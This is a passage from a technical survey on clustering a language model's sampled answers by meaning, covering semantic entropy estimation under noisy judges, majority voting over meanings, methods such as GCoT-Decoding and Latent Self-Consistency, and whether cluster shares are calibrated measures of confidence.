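Real judges are more likely to confuse some pairs of meanings than others. A judge might often equate two protein variants whose names differ by one character, but never equate either with a city. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such judges for three meanings. It replaces Δ with ΔM_ab, where the known table M gives a separate value for each pair of meanings a and b.

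The structure of the errors changes how fast the estimate improves. The values in the last column use 100 answers and Δ = 0.05, and again omit the constants:

| Judge | Order of the worst-case squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings observed directly | 1/n | 0.01 |
| Same error rates for all meanings | (n³Δ⁴)^(−1/2) | 0.40 |
| Error rates differ by pair, general case | (n⁴Δ⁶)^(−1/3) | 0.86 |
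| Only the rate of accepting true matches differs by meaning | (n⁵Δ⁸)^(−1/5) | 1 (the cap) |

The general case is slower because the number of matches may not distinguish the meanings. When all the error rates are the same, answers with a common meaning match more of the other answers than answers with a rare meaning do. When the rates differ by pair, some mixture of meanings can give every answer the same expected number of matches, whatever it means. For one of the tables Liu and colleagues examine, this happens when the meanings have shares of about 0.38, 0.40 and 0.23.

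Near such a mixture, statistics from pairs and triples of answers cannot distinguish a small change in the shares from its mirror image, even though one raises the entropy and the other lowers it. Telling them apart requires products of verdicts over four answers, which are noisier.

With some judges, different shares can also produce the same statistics. For the same table, shares of about (0.014, 0.715, 0.271) and (0.158, 0.008, 0.834), with entropies of 0.654 and 0.483, give identical values for every statistic of this kind on up to four answers. No estimator can reliably choose between them until there is enough data for statistics on five answers. Such pairs are common in theory. Liu and colleagues drew 200 tables at random, and of the 168 that met their conditions, 125 had at least one such pair.

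A single accuracy figure is not enough to correct the entropy, because two judges with the same average error rate can need very different numbers of answers. But more complicated errors are not always worse. The general case allows faster progress than the case in which only the rate at which a judge accepts true matches varies.

### Independent errors, known rates and weak judges

Both papers assume that the errors are independent, and this matters more than any other assumption. If the judge in the example with ten answers and a 5% false-match rate instead confuses the two meanings completely on 5% of questions and never on the rest, the average error rate is the same, but the chance of a false merge with connected components falls from 71% to 5%. All three rules then merge the answers on the same questions, so changing the rule doesn't help.

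Many known errors seem closer to this pattern than to independent random mistakes. A judge that equates "brain" with "central nervous system" will probably do so for most wordings of the two answers. Errors can also concentrate on a single answer. If a response contains an invented detail, the judge may not match it with any other response, and connected components then has no link through which to restore it to its cluster. The 71% figure illustrates the risk from scattered errors, but it doesn't predict the results for a particular judge.

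The error rates must also be known. According to Yu and Liu, they can be measured from pairs with known meanings, and for up to three meanings this does not slow the rate. But rates measured on trivia may be wrong for medical advice. The table that Liu and colleagues need is even harder to obtain, because it lists error rates between the specific meanings a model gives in answer to one question. They do not analyse the effect of small errors in the table.

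The slow rates apply to judges much weaker than the ones people use. With ten answers and Δ = 0.85, nΔ² is 7.2, far from zero. For a judge this good, Yu and Liu's upper bound depends on the number of answers n instead of N, so the main limit becomes a shortage of samples, which also causes a bias of its own. The theory is most useful for long or specialised answers, on which a judge may do little better than chance. Yu and Liu check their formulas by exact calculation and simulation, but not on verdicts from a real judge.

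### Repairing inconsistent verdicts

The most obvious remedy is to judge each pair three times and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts are independent, a false-match rate of 5% falls to 0.7% and a missed-match rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. In the ten-answer example, the chance of a false link falls from 71% to 16%, and the chance that the first-member rule keeps the six together rises from 59% to 87%. This triples the number of judgments, and repeating them doesn't help if the verdicts share the same mistake. An NLI model run twice on the same input normally gives the same label, so different judges or prompts are more likely to produce errors that cancel out.

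When verdicts contradict each other, correlation clustering looks for the grouping that overrules the fewest. If the judge makes one false link between the group of six and the group of four, keeping them apart overrules one verdict and merging them overrules 23, so the groups stay apart. Splitting an answer off from its group overrules fewer verdicts only if the answer fails to match more than half of the other members. If the judge misses 10% of true matches, the chance of that is 0.9% for each answer in the group of six and 2.8% for each in the group of four. Under the first-member rule, every answer after the first in its group has a 10% chance of failing to match its representative.

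The method needs a judgment on all 45 pairs, many more than the first-member rule needs here. Finding the best grouping is easy at this size because ten answers can form only 115,975 groupings, and a program can try them all. For large sets, the exact search becomes impractical and programs have to approximate. A similar method that takes less computation lets an answer join a cluster if it matches most of the members, which avoids relying on a single link or a single representative.

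Spectral clustering also uses the whole table, grouping answers by their patterns of matches. Yu and Liu cite an estimator that computes entropy from such clusters, but its guarantee holds only when the clustering has few errors. Their own estimator does not use clusters, so it can provide a confidence score but cannot select a reply.

A program can also check for wrong judgments without human labels. Shuffling the answers and clustering them again shows whether the result depends on their order. With a full table of pairwise judgments, the program can count the triples of answers in which two pairs match and the third does not. At the error rates in the example, about 14 of the 120 triples would be inconsistent in this way. A high count is a good reason to distrust the clusters, but a count of zero is only weak evidence that they are right, because a judge that always confuses the same two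 meanings is consistent.

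## Whether the largest cluster is the right answer to return

After clustering, a program can return an answer from the largest cluster. This is majority voting on meanings instead of strings, and it selects the most common meaning among the model's answers. Clustering errors can change which cluster is largest, but the result can be wrong even when the clusters are perfect, because the most common meaning may be false.

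### Which member, which cluster and how much each vote counts

If all the members of a cluster mean the same thing, any of them should do, but methods differ in which one they return. Ahmed and Elafifi and *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* return a central member. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses the most frequent wording. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for language-model agents, compares three answers and, if at least two agree, returns the shortest of those. The shortest answer is less likely to contain a detail that only one sample gave.

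The choice of which member of the winning group to return can matter more than the clustering algorithm. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, *GCoT-Decoding* scored 54.6% with Gemma 7B when it returned the first member, 47.8% with the most central member and 48.2% with the most confident one. Switching between four clustering algorithms changed the score by at most 0.3 points. Either the groups mixed right and wrong answers, or some correct paraphrases were marked wrong because they didn't contain the reference phrase. The first member has an advantage because *GCoT-Decoding* generates answers in order of their first token's probability, highest first. With ordinary random sampling, the first member is no better on average than any other.

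Ties need a rule too. If a model gives one meaning 60% of the time and another 40%, four samples tie 35% of the time and ten samples 20%. An odd number of samples prevents ties when there are only two meanings, but not when there are three. Ahmed and Elafifi pick the tied cluster with the lower label, which always produces a reply but hides the tie. *D-Mem* treats three different answers as a lack of consensus and handles them separately. A program could also draw more samples until one cluster leads.

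A plain count gives each sample one vote. Weighting each vote by the probability of its text counts that probability twice, because random sampling already produces probable answers more often. Suppose a model answers Paris in three wordings with probability 0.2 each and Rome in one wording with probability 0.4. In a plain count, Paris gets 0.6 of the votes on average and Rome gets 0.4. With probability weights, the expected totals per sample are 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for Paris and 0.4² = 0.16 for Rome, so Rome wins. Adding the probability of each distinct wording only once avoids the double counting.

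Confidence is a better reason to weight votes unequally if it contains information that the count lacks. *CGES* (2025), a method for stopping sampling early, derives its weights from Bayes' rule. It assumes that the samples are independent, that every candidate is equally likely to be correct at the start, and that the level of confidence does not by itself favour any candidate. For example, if there are two candidates, A and B, and answers with confidence 0.6 and 0.9 are right 60% and 90% of the time, three answers for A with confidence 0.6 multiply the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4. One answer for B with confidence 0.9 multiplies the odds of B by 9, so B should win despite having fewer votes. If the confidence is inflated, the same calculation lets one overconfident answer outweigh a correct majority.

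### What the count reveals about the model

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, give a Bayesian argument for the plain count. Suppose a model can express K meanings with unknown probabilities θ₁, …, θ_K, and N samples fall into clusters of sizes n₁, …, n_K. A symmetric Dirichlet prior treats all the meanings alike before any samples arrive. Its density is proportional to

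Π θᵢ^(α−1),

with the same α for every meaning. If α is 1, all sets of probabilities are equally likely in advance. The samples multiply this density by Π θᵢ^(nᵢ), so the posterior is proportional to Π θᵢ^(α+nᵢ−1). For α of at least 1, it peaks at

θ̂ᵢ = (α + nᵢ − 1) / (Kα + N − K).

The denominator is the same for every meaning, so the largest cluster has the highest estimated probability. For smaller α the posterior peak can be ill-defined, but the posterior average, (α + nᵢ)/(Kα + N), ranks the meanings in the same order for any positive α. With clusters of six, three and one answers and α = 1, the peak is at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the averages are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15.

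The largest cluster in a small sample may not be the meaning the model is most likely to produce. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) uses the same posterior with α = 1 to compute the chance that the leading answer is the most probable, and stops sampling when that chance is high enough. It compares only the top two answers to save computation. A lead of six to three gives a chance of 83%, and a lead of eight to one gives 99%.

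For two meanings, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the vote misses the favourite. If the favourite has probability θ > 1/2 and the program draws k independent samples, the chance that it fails to win an outright majority is at most

exp(−2k(θ − 1/2)²).

For θ = 0.6, the bound on the chance of failure is 82% with ten samples and 14% with 100. Counting ties as failures, the exact chances are 37% and 3%. The bound is therefore loose, but it correctly implies that the chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of samples grows.

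This guarantee applies to the model's most probable meaning, which may be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the bound for when that meaning is correct and for when it is wrong. If the correct answer has probability ρ below 1/2 and there is only one alternative, the vote converges on the wrong answer, and the chance that a vote over k samples is still right is at most exp(−2k(1/2 − ρ)²). For ρ = 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, while a vote over 100 samples is right about 2% of the time.

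With more than two meanings, what matters is the margin γ between the favourite and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over k samples returns the favourite with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) exp(−kγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows with 1/γ², so halving the margin takes about four times as many. Good clustering can help here, because it adds up the probabilities of different wordings. In the example with three wordings of Paris, Rome leads by 0.2 when the program compares strings, and Paris leads by 0.2 when it compares meanings.

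These results imply a ceiling on accuracy. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) distinguish coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from selection, the fraction for which the program returns a correct answer. Coverage keeps rising with more samples. Voting levels off at the fraction of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct, which they report happens within a few dozen samples. Accuracy can even fall after that, because when the most common answer is wrong, a vote over a few samples sometimes picks the right answer by luck, while a vote over many almost never does.

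### GCoT-Decoding

*GCoT-Decoding* tries to change which answers enter the vote. It starts ten solutions from different first tokens (the model's 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 8th choices, and so on) and continues each with the most likely token at every step. If the model's confidence drops sharply partway through, the method goes back to that point and tries other continuations. It then adds "So the answer is:" to each solution and has the model write a short answer.

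The confidence of an answer is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, with a higher weight for longer reasoning. An answer joins the first group whose first member has a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8, or starts a new group if there is none. The program adds up the confidence of the answers in each group and returns the first member of the group with the highest total.

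| Task | Model | One answer, most likely tokens | Self-consistency, 10 samples | *GCoT-Decoding* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 7B | 11.6 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 28.5 | 41.7 |
| Passage questions (SQuAD) | Gemma 7B | 42.8 | 36.7 | 54.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 43.2 | 67.2 |
| Naming a category | Gemma 7B | 16.8 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 14.1 | 20.0 |

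The maths figures are percentages of correct answers, and the rest are percentages of responses that contain the reference answer. On SQuAD, voting on strings did worse than not voting, which is consistent with votes being split among different wordings of the same answer. *GCoT-Decoding* did not always score highest. With Qwen2.5 14B, it scored 38.9% on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, compared with 44.4% for a single answer.

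These comparisons change both how the program generates answers and how it combines them, but further tests separate the two. Returning the single most confident answer instead of grouping lowered Gemma's score on SQuAD from 54.6% to 41.9%, so combining the answers helped. When ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.7 replaced the special search, the grouped answers scored 45.0% for Gemma and 52.6% for Llama, compared with 40.1% and 57.2% for one ordinary sample. Grouping random samples therefore helped Gemma and hurt Llama, and much of the method's success depends on its search for varied answers. It remains unclear how much the confidence weights add to a plain count of the same groups.

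### Latent Self-Consistency

Oh and Lee designed Latent Self-Consistency to find the majority answer without extracting short answers. The program appends six special tokens to each response and averages the model's internal states at those tokens to get a vector. Only the six tokens' embeddings are trainable, a total of 24,576 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. For responses to the same question, training moves vectors closer together if the responses reach the same final answer and farther apart if they don't. The training labels are answers extracted from the model's own responses.

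The method doesn't form explicit clusters. It scores each response by its similarity to the others, with extra weight on close neighbours so that a few outliers have little effect, and returns the response with the highest score. A variant estimates the size of the majority from the point where similarity drops most sharply and ignores responses beyond it. The following are average accuracies on six short-answer benchmarks, with ten samples per question:

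| Model | One response | Exact-match vote | Universal self-consistency | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

Latent Self-Consistency performs about as well as exact-match voting, and it also works when no two answers have the same wording. Its gains are smaller on long answers. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of true answers from 39.9% to 43.5% for the small Llama model and from 48.0% to 48.8% for the large one. It improved news summaries only slightly.

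Oh and Lee also measured how often each method picks a response from the true majority, which they identified by exact matching for short answers and with GPT-4.1 for long ones. Averaged over the three models, Latent Self-Consistency did so 97.8% of the time on short answers and 92.4% on long ones, compared with 88.2% and 79.6% for universal self-consistency.

Finding the majority more reliably did not always produce better answers. With Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, Latent Self-Consistency picked a majority response 94.1% of the time and universal self-consistency 86.5%, yet universal self-consistency returned more true answers (50.6% against 48.8%). Oh and Lee attribute such cases to biases in how the other methods score responses, and say the remaining limit is the model's generations. But if a method returns more true answers by departing from the majority, the majority response was sometimes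 the wrong one to return, which is unsurprising for questions about misconceptions.

### Clusters as a training signal

The vote can also be used to train the model on questions without known answers. Test-time reinforcement learning treats the majority answer as the label and rewards the model for matching it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the model's most probable answer is false, drawing more samples makes a false label more likely. Training on that label then affects the model's future answers as well.

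Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, use the largest cluster more cautiously. For each input, they sample 64 responses, cluster the embeddings by density and keep only the largest cluster. They score each remaining response by its average similarity to the others in the cluster. They then train the model with Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of the highest-scoring response relative to the lowest-scoring one.

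They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into English and on summarization. Exact-match voting cannot work on such tasks, so they compared one answer from the model before training with one after it. Of 66 scores, 64 improved, one stayed the same and one fell by 0.1 points. The gains varied widely. On French texts, the word-overlap score BLEU rose from 13.6 to 20.3 for Qwen 1.5B, but only from 24.3 to 24.7 for Llama 8B.

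When Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and dispreferred examples, the trained models nearly always did worse than before training. Some models improve even with meaningless rewards, so this decline is good evidence that the similarity scores identify better responses. Training on self-assigned grades or on the model's own confidence sometimes produced larger gains, but it also caused some collapses. Training on confidence reduced Llama 8B's BLEU on German texts from 20.2 to 0.

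Cluster size was a poor signal for choosing preference pairs. Taking the preferred example from the largest cluster and the dispreferred one from the smallest led to much worse results than choosing both from the largest. Removing the clustering step and scoring all 64 responses made little difference for Qwen 1.5B but hurt Llama 1B, which produced more off-topic responses. The largest cluster was therefore useful mainly for filtering out bad samples. In a different kind of training, however, EMPO, which rewards every response according to the size of its cluster, gave steadier results across runs than rewards based on similarity, probably because it does not rank nearly identical responses.

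### Wrong answers that agree

The largest cluster can be a mistake that many samples share, and drawing more samples from the same model does not help. One remedy is to weight the votes by confidence. In an example from *GCoT-Decoding*, a model is asked what category three wars belong to. Three solutions give some form of "diplomatic initiatives", with confidences of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.09, and one gives the correct answer, "historical wars", with a confidence of 0.81. Counting the votes returns the mistake, while summing the confidences returns the correct answer by 0.81 to 0.49.

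Correct alternatives also had higher confidence on 100 maths questions for which the model's first solution was wrong, with averages of 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.09 to 0.20 for incorrect ones. In the original tests of self-consistency, however, weighting by the probability of the whole solution gave no improvement. *GCoT-Decoding* measures confidence only on the final answer, which may explain the difference. Neither kind of weighting would help with a misconception that the model states confidently.

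Another reply is to pool answers from different models, as *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* does. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Wang, Fan and colleagues give a bound for voters that are each right with probability p and whose errors have correlation r. For m voters, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

V / (V + m²(p − 1/2)²), where V = p(1 − p)(m + m(m − 1)r).

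If ten voters are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is at most 15% when their errors are independent and at most 49% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Models trained on similar text may make many of the same errors.

The most reliable remedy is a check that doesn't depend on agreement, such as running code on tests or verifying a proof. Bay and Yearick point out that a checker can identify a correct answer however rare it is, but that most questions don't have one.

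### Several good answers

When a question has several correct answers, the largest cluster can be wrong even if most samples are correct, because the correct samples are divided among several clusters. For "Name a planet with rings", any correct answer is acceptable. But if two of nine samples name Saturn, two name Jupiter, two name Uranus and three name Mars, the largest cluster is Mars, although two-thirds of the samples are correct. Judging meaning more accurately would not fix this, because the three correct answers differ in meaning and belong in separate clusters.

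On questions of opinion, the rule returns the most common view and discards the others. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that it gives no sign that there was a choice. Wang, Fan and colleagues take votes only within a role, such as a nationality or a moral philosophy. In survey data they give, 69% of Belgians chose option C and 54% of French respondents chose option A. Pooling the two countries equally would return only C, while voting within each country keeps both answers. Their full training method improved accuracy on such questions, but it combines this vote with several other changes, so the results don't show how much the vote contributed.

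A program can separate the possible meanings of an ambiguous question before sampling answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* has the model write several clarified versions of the question and samples answers to each. It then ranks the clusters of answers by size and applies conformal prediction to a representative of each. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return a set of answers large enough to contain an acceptable one at a chosen rate. A set suits users who can compare alternatives, but not a program that needs a single reply.

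### Long answers that agree in part

Suppose three responses each make three claims, and each response gets a different claim wrong. Every correct claim then appears in two of the three responses, but no two responses have the same meaning as a whole. Each response therefore forms its own cluster, and whichever one the program returns contains an error.

An alternative is to vote on parts of responses instead of whole responses. Oh and Lee describe an existing method, fine-grained self-consistency, that checks for agreement among segments of the responses and has the model write a new response from them. In the example, this could produce an answer with all three correct claims, which would be better than any of the samples. However, it requires more generation, and the new response may contain errors that no sample made.

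Claims that win separate votes can also contradict one another. Suppose three responses all include the rule that a doctor should prescribe a drug if and only if it is both safe and effective. In the first, the drug is safe and effective, so the doctor should prescribe it. In the second it is safe but ineffective, and in the third it is effective but unsafe, so in both the doctor should not prescribe it. The claims that the drug is safe, that it is effective, and that the doctor should not prescribe it each win by two votes to one. A program that combines claims therefore has to check that the result is consistent, whereas returning one whole response at least keeps a single answer's reasoning intact.

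### Every answer alone, or all together

If the judge is so strict that every answer gets its own cluster, all the clusters tie. A rule that breaks ties by taking the earliest answer then returns the first sample, and the compute spent on the others is wasted. Loosening the judge or extracting a shorter answer from each sample may restore some agreement. Jiang and colleagues found that allowing very small clusters fragmented the responses and generally made training less effective, so they recommend a higher minimum cluster size.

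When no answers match, a program can also score each response separately. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* with a few solved examples, which someone has to supply. A response's score rises if the examples make it more probable, and falls if it makes the examples' own answers more probable, which they treat as a sign that it copies surface patterns. Choosing among five GPT-4o responses, the method averaged 71.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for a random choice and 69.4% for universal self-consistency.

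Small chat models more often have the opposite problem, with nearly all samples falling into one cluster. In Ahmed and Elafifi's tests on open-ended prompts, the largest cluster held a median of 97% of the samples from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, but only 38% of those from the base model. Ignoring the clusters and returning the most central of all the samples worked just as well as choosing from the largest cluster. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the samples more varied but lowered answer quality by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale, and voting recovered only 0.17 points of that loss.

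Some of this apparent agreement may come from the embeddings. For the prompt "Should I buy a horse?", 98% of 64 responses fell into one cluster, although they listed different factors to consider. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure treats responses that share a template as the same even when their content differs. A judge that compared the factors would find more distinct answers, but it would then have to handle long answers that agree only in part.

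## Whether cluster shares are a sound measure of confidence

When 97% of a model's samples fall into one cluster, the answer is 97% likely to be right only if the model's agreement with itself tracks its accuracy. That depends on how its developers trained it, how many samples the program drew, whether the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and which number the program takes from the clusters.

### Largest share, number of clusters and entropy

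Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of seven, two and one. The largest share is 0.7, the number of clusters is 3, and the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Other splits of ten answers show how the three numbers can part:

| Cluster sizes | Largest share | Number of clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.80 |
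| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |

The largest cluster's share is a better guide than entropy to whether the returned answer is right, because it refers to that particular answer, while entropy describes how scattered the answers are as a whole. If a model's shares match its accuracy, the leading answer in the 7–2–1 split is right 70% of the time and either answer in the 5–5 split is right 50% of the time. Entropy still rates the 7–2–1 split as more uncertain, because it also depends on how the minority answers divide.

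With ten samples, entropy depends mostly on the number of clusters. Two clusters give an entropy between 0.33 and 0.69, three give 0.64 to 1.09, and four give 0.94 to 1.37, so the ranges barely overlap. Shi, Yue and colleagues argue that, in models that accept images, the number of clusters dominates discrete semantic entropy, and that the score therefore cannot be used to recognise answers that vary but remain coherent.

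A count of meanings can detect errors well, though. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* ranked ten uncertainty scores by comparing their AUROCs head to head on five models and four datasets. Kernel language entropy and two estimates of how many meanings the model can produce were each plausibly the best, and all three did better than semantic entropy, even the version with token probabilities. The order is not settled, because one of the two estimates, Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score, did worse than discrete semantic entropy in Li and Du's tests.

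Entropy has no fixed scale either. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of samples, so a score of 1.5 means something different with five samples than with fifty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides by that maximum, so with ten samples an entropy of 0.80 becomes 0.35. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.65, which can be mistaken for the probability that the answer is right.

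### A good ranking can come with bad probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a program reports a confidence of 0.9 on 100 questions and gets 75 right, and reports 0.6 on another 100 and gets 45 right. Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence would make each one match the fraction of right answers without changing the AUROC. A program that reports its overall accuracy, 60%, for every question is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

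The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. In the example with two groups of 100 questions, the ECE is 0.15.

Hoche and colleagues report both AUROC and ECE, and one can improve while the other gets worse. On TriviaQA, their trained encoder greatly improved the AUROC of kernel language entropy but slightly worsened its ECE, from 0.127 to 0.140. For semantic entropy on the same questions, it improved both, lowering the ECE from 0.212 to 0.133. Hoche and colleagues first fitted a conversion from entropy to confidence on separate labelled questions, because entropies are not probabilities. The ECE figures therefore show how well calibrated a score can become with labels, and a raw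 cluster share may be much worse calibrated.

Lamb and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on ranking and neglected calibration. They found that the common practice of fixing the sampling temperature in advance gives systematically miscalibrated confidence, so they tune the temperature instead. For example, if a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first answer's share is about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. At most one of these shares can match the model's accuracy on such questions. For two-way choices like this one, the ranking of questions by confidence is the same at every temperature, so an AUROC would not reveal the miscalibration.

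### What ten samples miss

A meaning that the model gives 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of not appearing in ten samples. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time therefore has the same chance of giving it in all ten. If the model's underlying probabilities are well calibrated, the program then reports 100% confidence in an answer that is right 90% of the time.

Missing meanings lower the estimated entropy. If a model's answers have three meanings with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80, but the entropy computed from ten samples averages only 0.69. An estimate from one set of samples can be too high, but the average estimate is always too low, because random variation in the shares makes the distribution look more uneven than it is. The largest share, by contrast, is overestimated on average. When a model is evenly split between two answers, the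 larger cluster in ten samples holds an average of 62% of them.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* borrows its correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species an expedition failed to find. The method rests on singletons, which are meanings that occur exactly once. Many singletons suggest that further samples would turn up new meanings. With f₁ singletons among n answers and k clusters, the Good–Turing estimates are

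coverage Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n and number of meanings = k/Ĉ.

For the 7–2–1 split, coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3.3. The program shrinks every observed share p to Ĉp, which leaves 10% of the probability for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that size would appear in the sample at all:

H = −Σ Ĉp ln(Ĉp) / (1 − (1 − Ĉp)ⁿ).

This gives 1.00 instead of 0.80. If the model's answers have only those three meanings, with those probabilities, 1.00 is too high, but the correction only has to be better on average over many samples.

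Good–Turing breaks down at both extremes. With no singletons it makes no correction, and with nothing but singletons it divides by zero. The paper's hybrid estimator therefore takes the larger of the Good–Turing number and the eigenvalue score, and uses the eigenvalue score alone when every answer has its own cluster. To test it, the researchers compared estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy from 100 samples. The following mean squared errors are averages over the five models:

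| Dataset | Uncorrected | Good–Turing correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Even so, an error of 0.77 on BioASQ means that estimates were typically off by almost 0.9, when the uncorrected entropy of ten samples can be at most 2.30. The target is also imperfect, because even 100 samples miss rare meanings.

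The correction takes the clusters as given, so it makes some judging errors worse. Suppose all ten answers agree but the judge wrongly splits one off. The true entropy is 0, the uncorrected estimate is 0.33, and the Good–Turing correction raises it to 0.53 because it counts the false split as a singleton. If the judge makes many false splits, it may be better to leave the estimate uncorrected.

*SENECA* estimates the total probability m of unseen meanings without relying on singletons alone. It chooses m so that, if unseen meanings had total probability m, ten new samples would miss about that much on average. For an 8–2 split with one unseen meaning, this gives roughly 5%, while Good–Turing gives zero. In simulations with ten samples from 72 distributions, *SENECA* had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than samples. A variant for detecting wrong answers from language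 models had the third-highest overall AUROC among the methods compared.

Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, use more of the data. Their estimator discards the category labels and keeps only how many categories occurred once, twice, three times and so on. It then finds the spread of category probabilities that makes those numbers most likely, and computes the entropy from that spread. The fit can include unseen categories, because a category with a small probability can easily have a count of zero. They illustrate this with a butterfly collection from the 1940s in which 118 species appeared once and 304 known species did not appear at all. The fitted model passed a standard test against these counts, while a model based on the observed frequencies clearly failed.

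Ma and Yang also apply the estimator to language models, but it helps most with data that has very many categories. Ten answers in three clusters give only three counts, which many distributions would fit about equally well. The hybrid has more information here because its eigenvalue score also uses the similarity between answers.

### When shares match accuracy

The best evidence for trusting cluster shares comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest cluster's share with how often that cluster's answer was right. They ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. For factual questions and for answers in full sentences, a Qwen3 model extracted and grouped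 the answers.

Base models are trained only to predict text, not to make their cluster shares match their accuracy, but they were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Among questions where the largest cluster held about 70% of the sampled answers, that cluster's answer was right about 70% of the time. This held for both single-word and full-sentence answers, and models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones.

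Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Take a group of questions on which a model gives its leading meaning a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The part of its average loss that depends on this probability is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696.

Lowering the leading meaning's probability to 0.6, and raising the probabilities of all other answers in proportion, reduces the loss to 0.673. A miscalibrated model can therefore always lower its loss by a simple adjustment that depends only on the leading meaning's share. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

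The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn, which has been only partly proved. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes its first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. That is plausible when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when it requires a long calculation.

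They tested this condition by training small adapters to predict the distribution of a Qwen2.5 model's final answers from the question alone. On grade-school maths problems, the models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

Later training often worsens calibration, and post-trained chat models were frequently overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) was not. This is consistent with the theory, because DPO rewards preferred answers instead of minimising the prediction loss.

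Cluster shares also stop matching accuracy when models write out their reasoning, and the direction of the error is less predictable. Base models that reasoned through grade-school problems were underconfident. The leading answer was almost always right, but its share was well below 100% because many individual attempts went wrong in different ways. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on a harder set, so no single correction would fix both.

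Most models in use today have had extensive post-training, and many reason before they answer. For these models, a cluster share of 70% is a score that needs to be converted into a probability using labelled questions of the same kind. Even when shares match accuracy well, they do so only on average over a set of questions. A model that is right on 70% of all questions with a 70% share may be right on 90% of those about geography and 50% of those about medicine.

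### Agreement on a wrong answer

The main argument against trusting cluster shares is that a model can make the same error consistently. Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy cannot detect such errors. If every sampled answer gives the same wrong meaning, the largest share is 1 and the entropy is 0. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, so the uncertainty over meanings is low, although the model's internal state resembles its state when uncertain.

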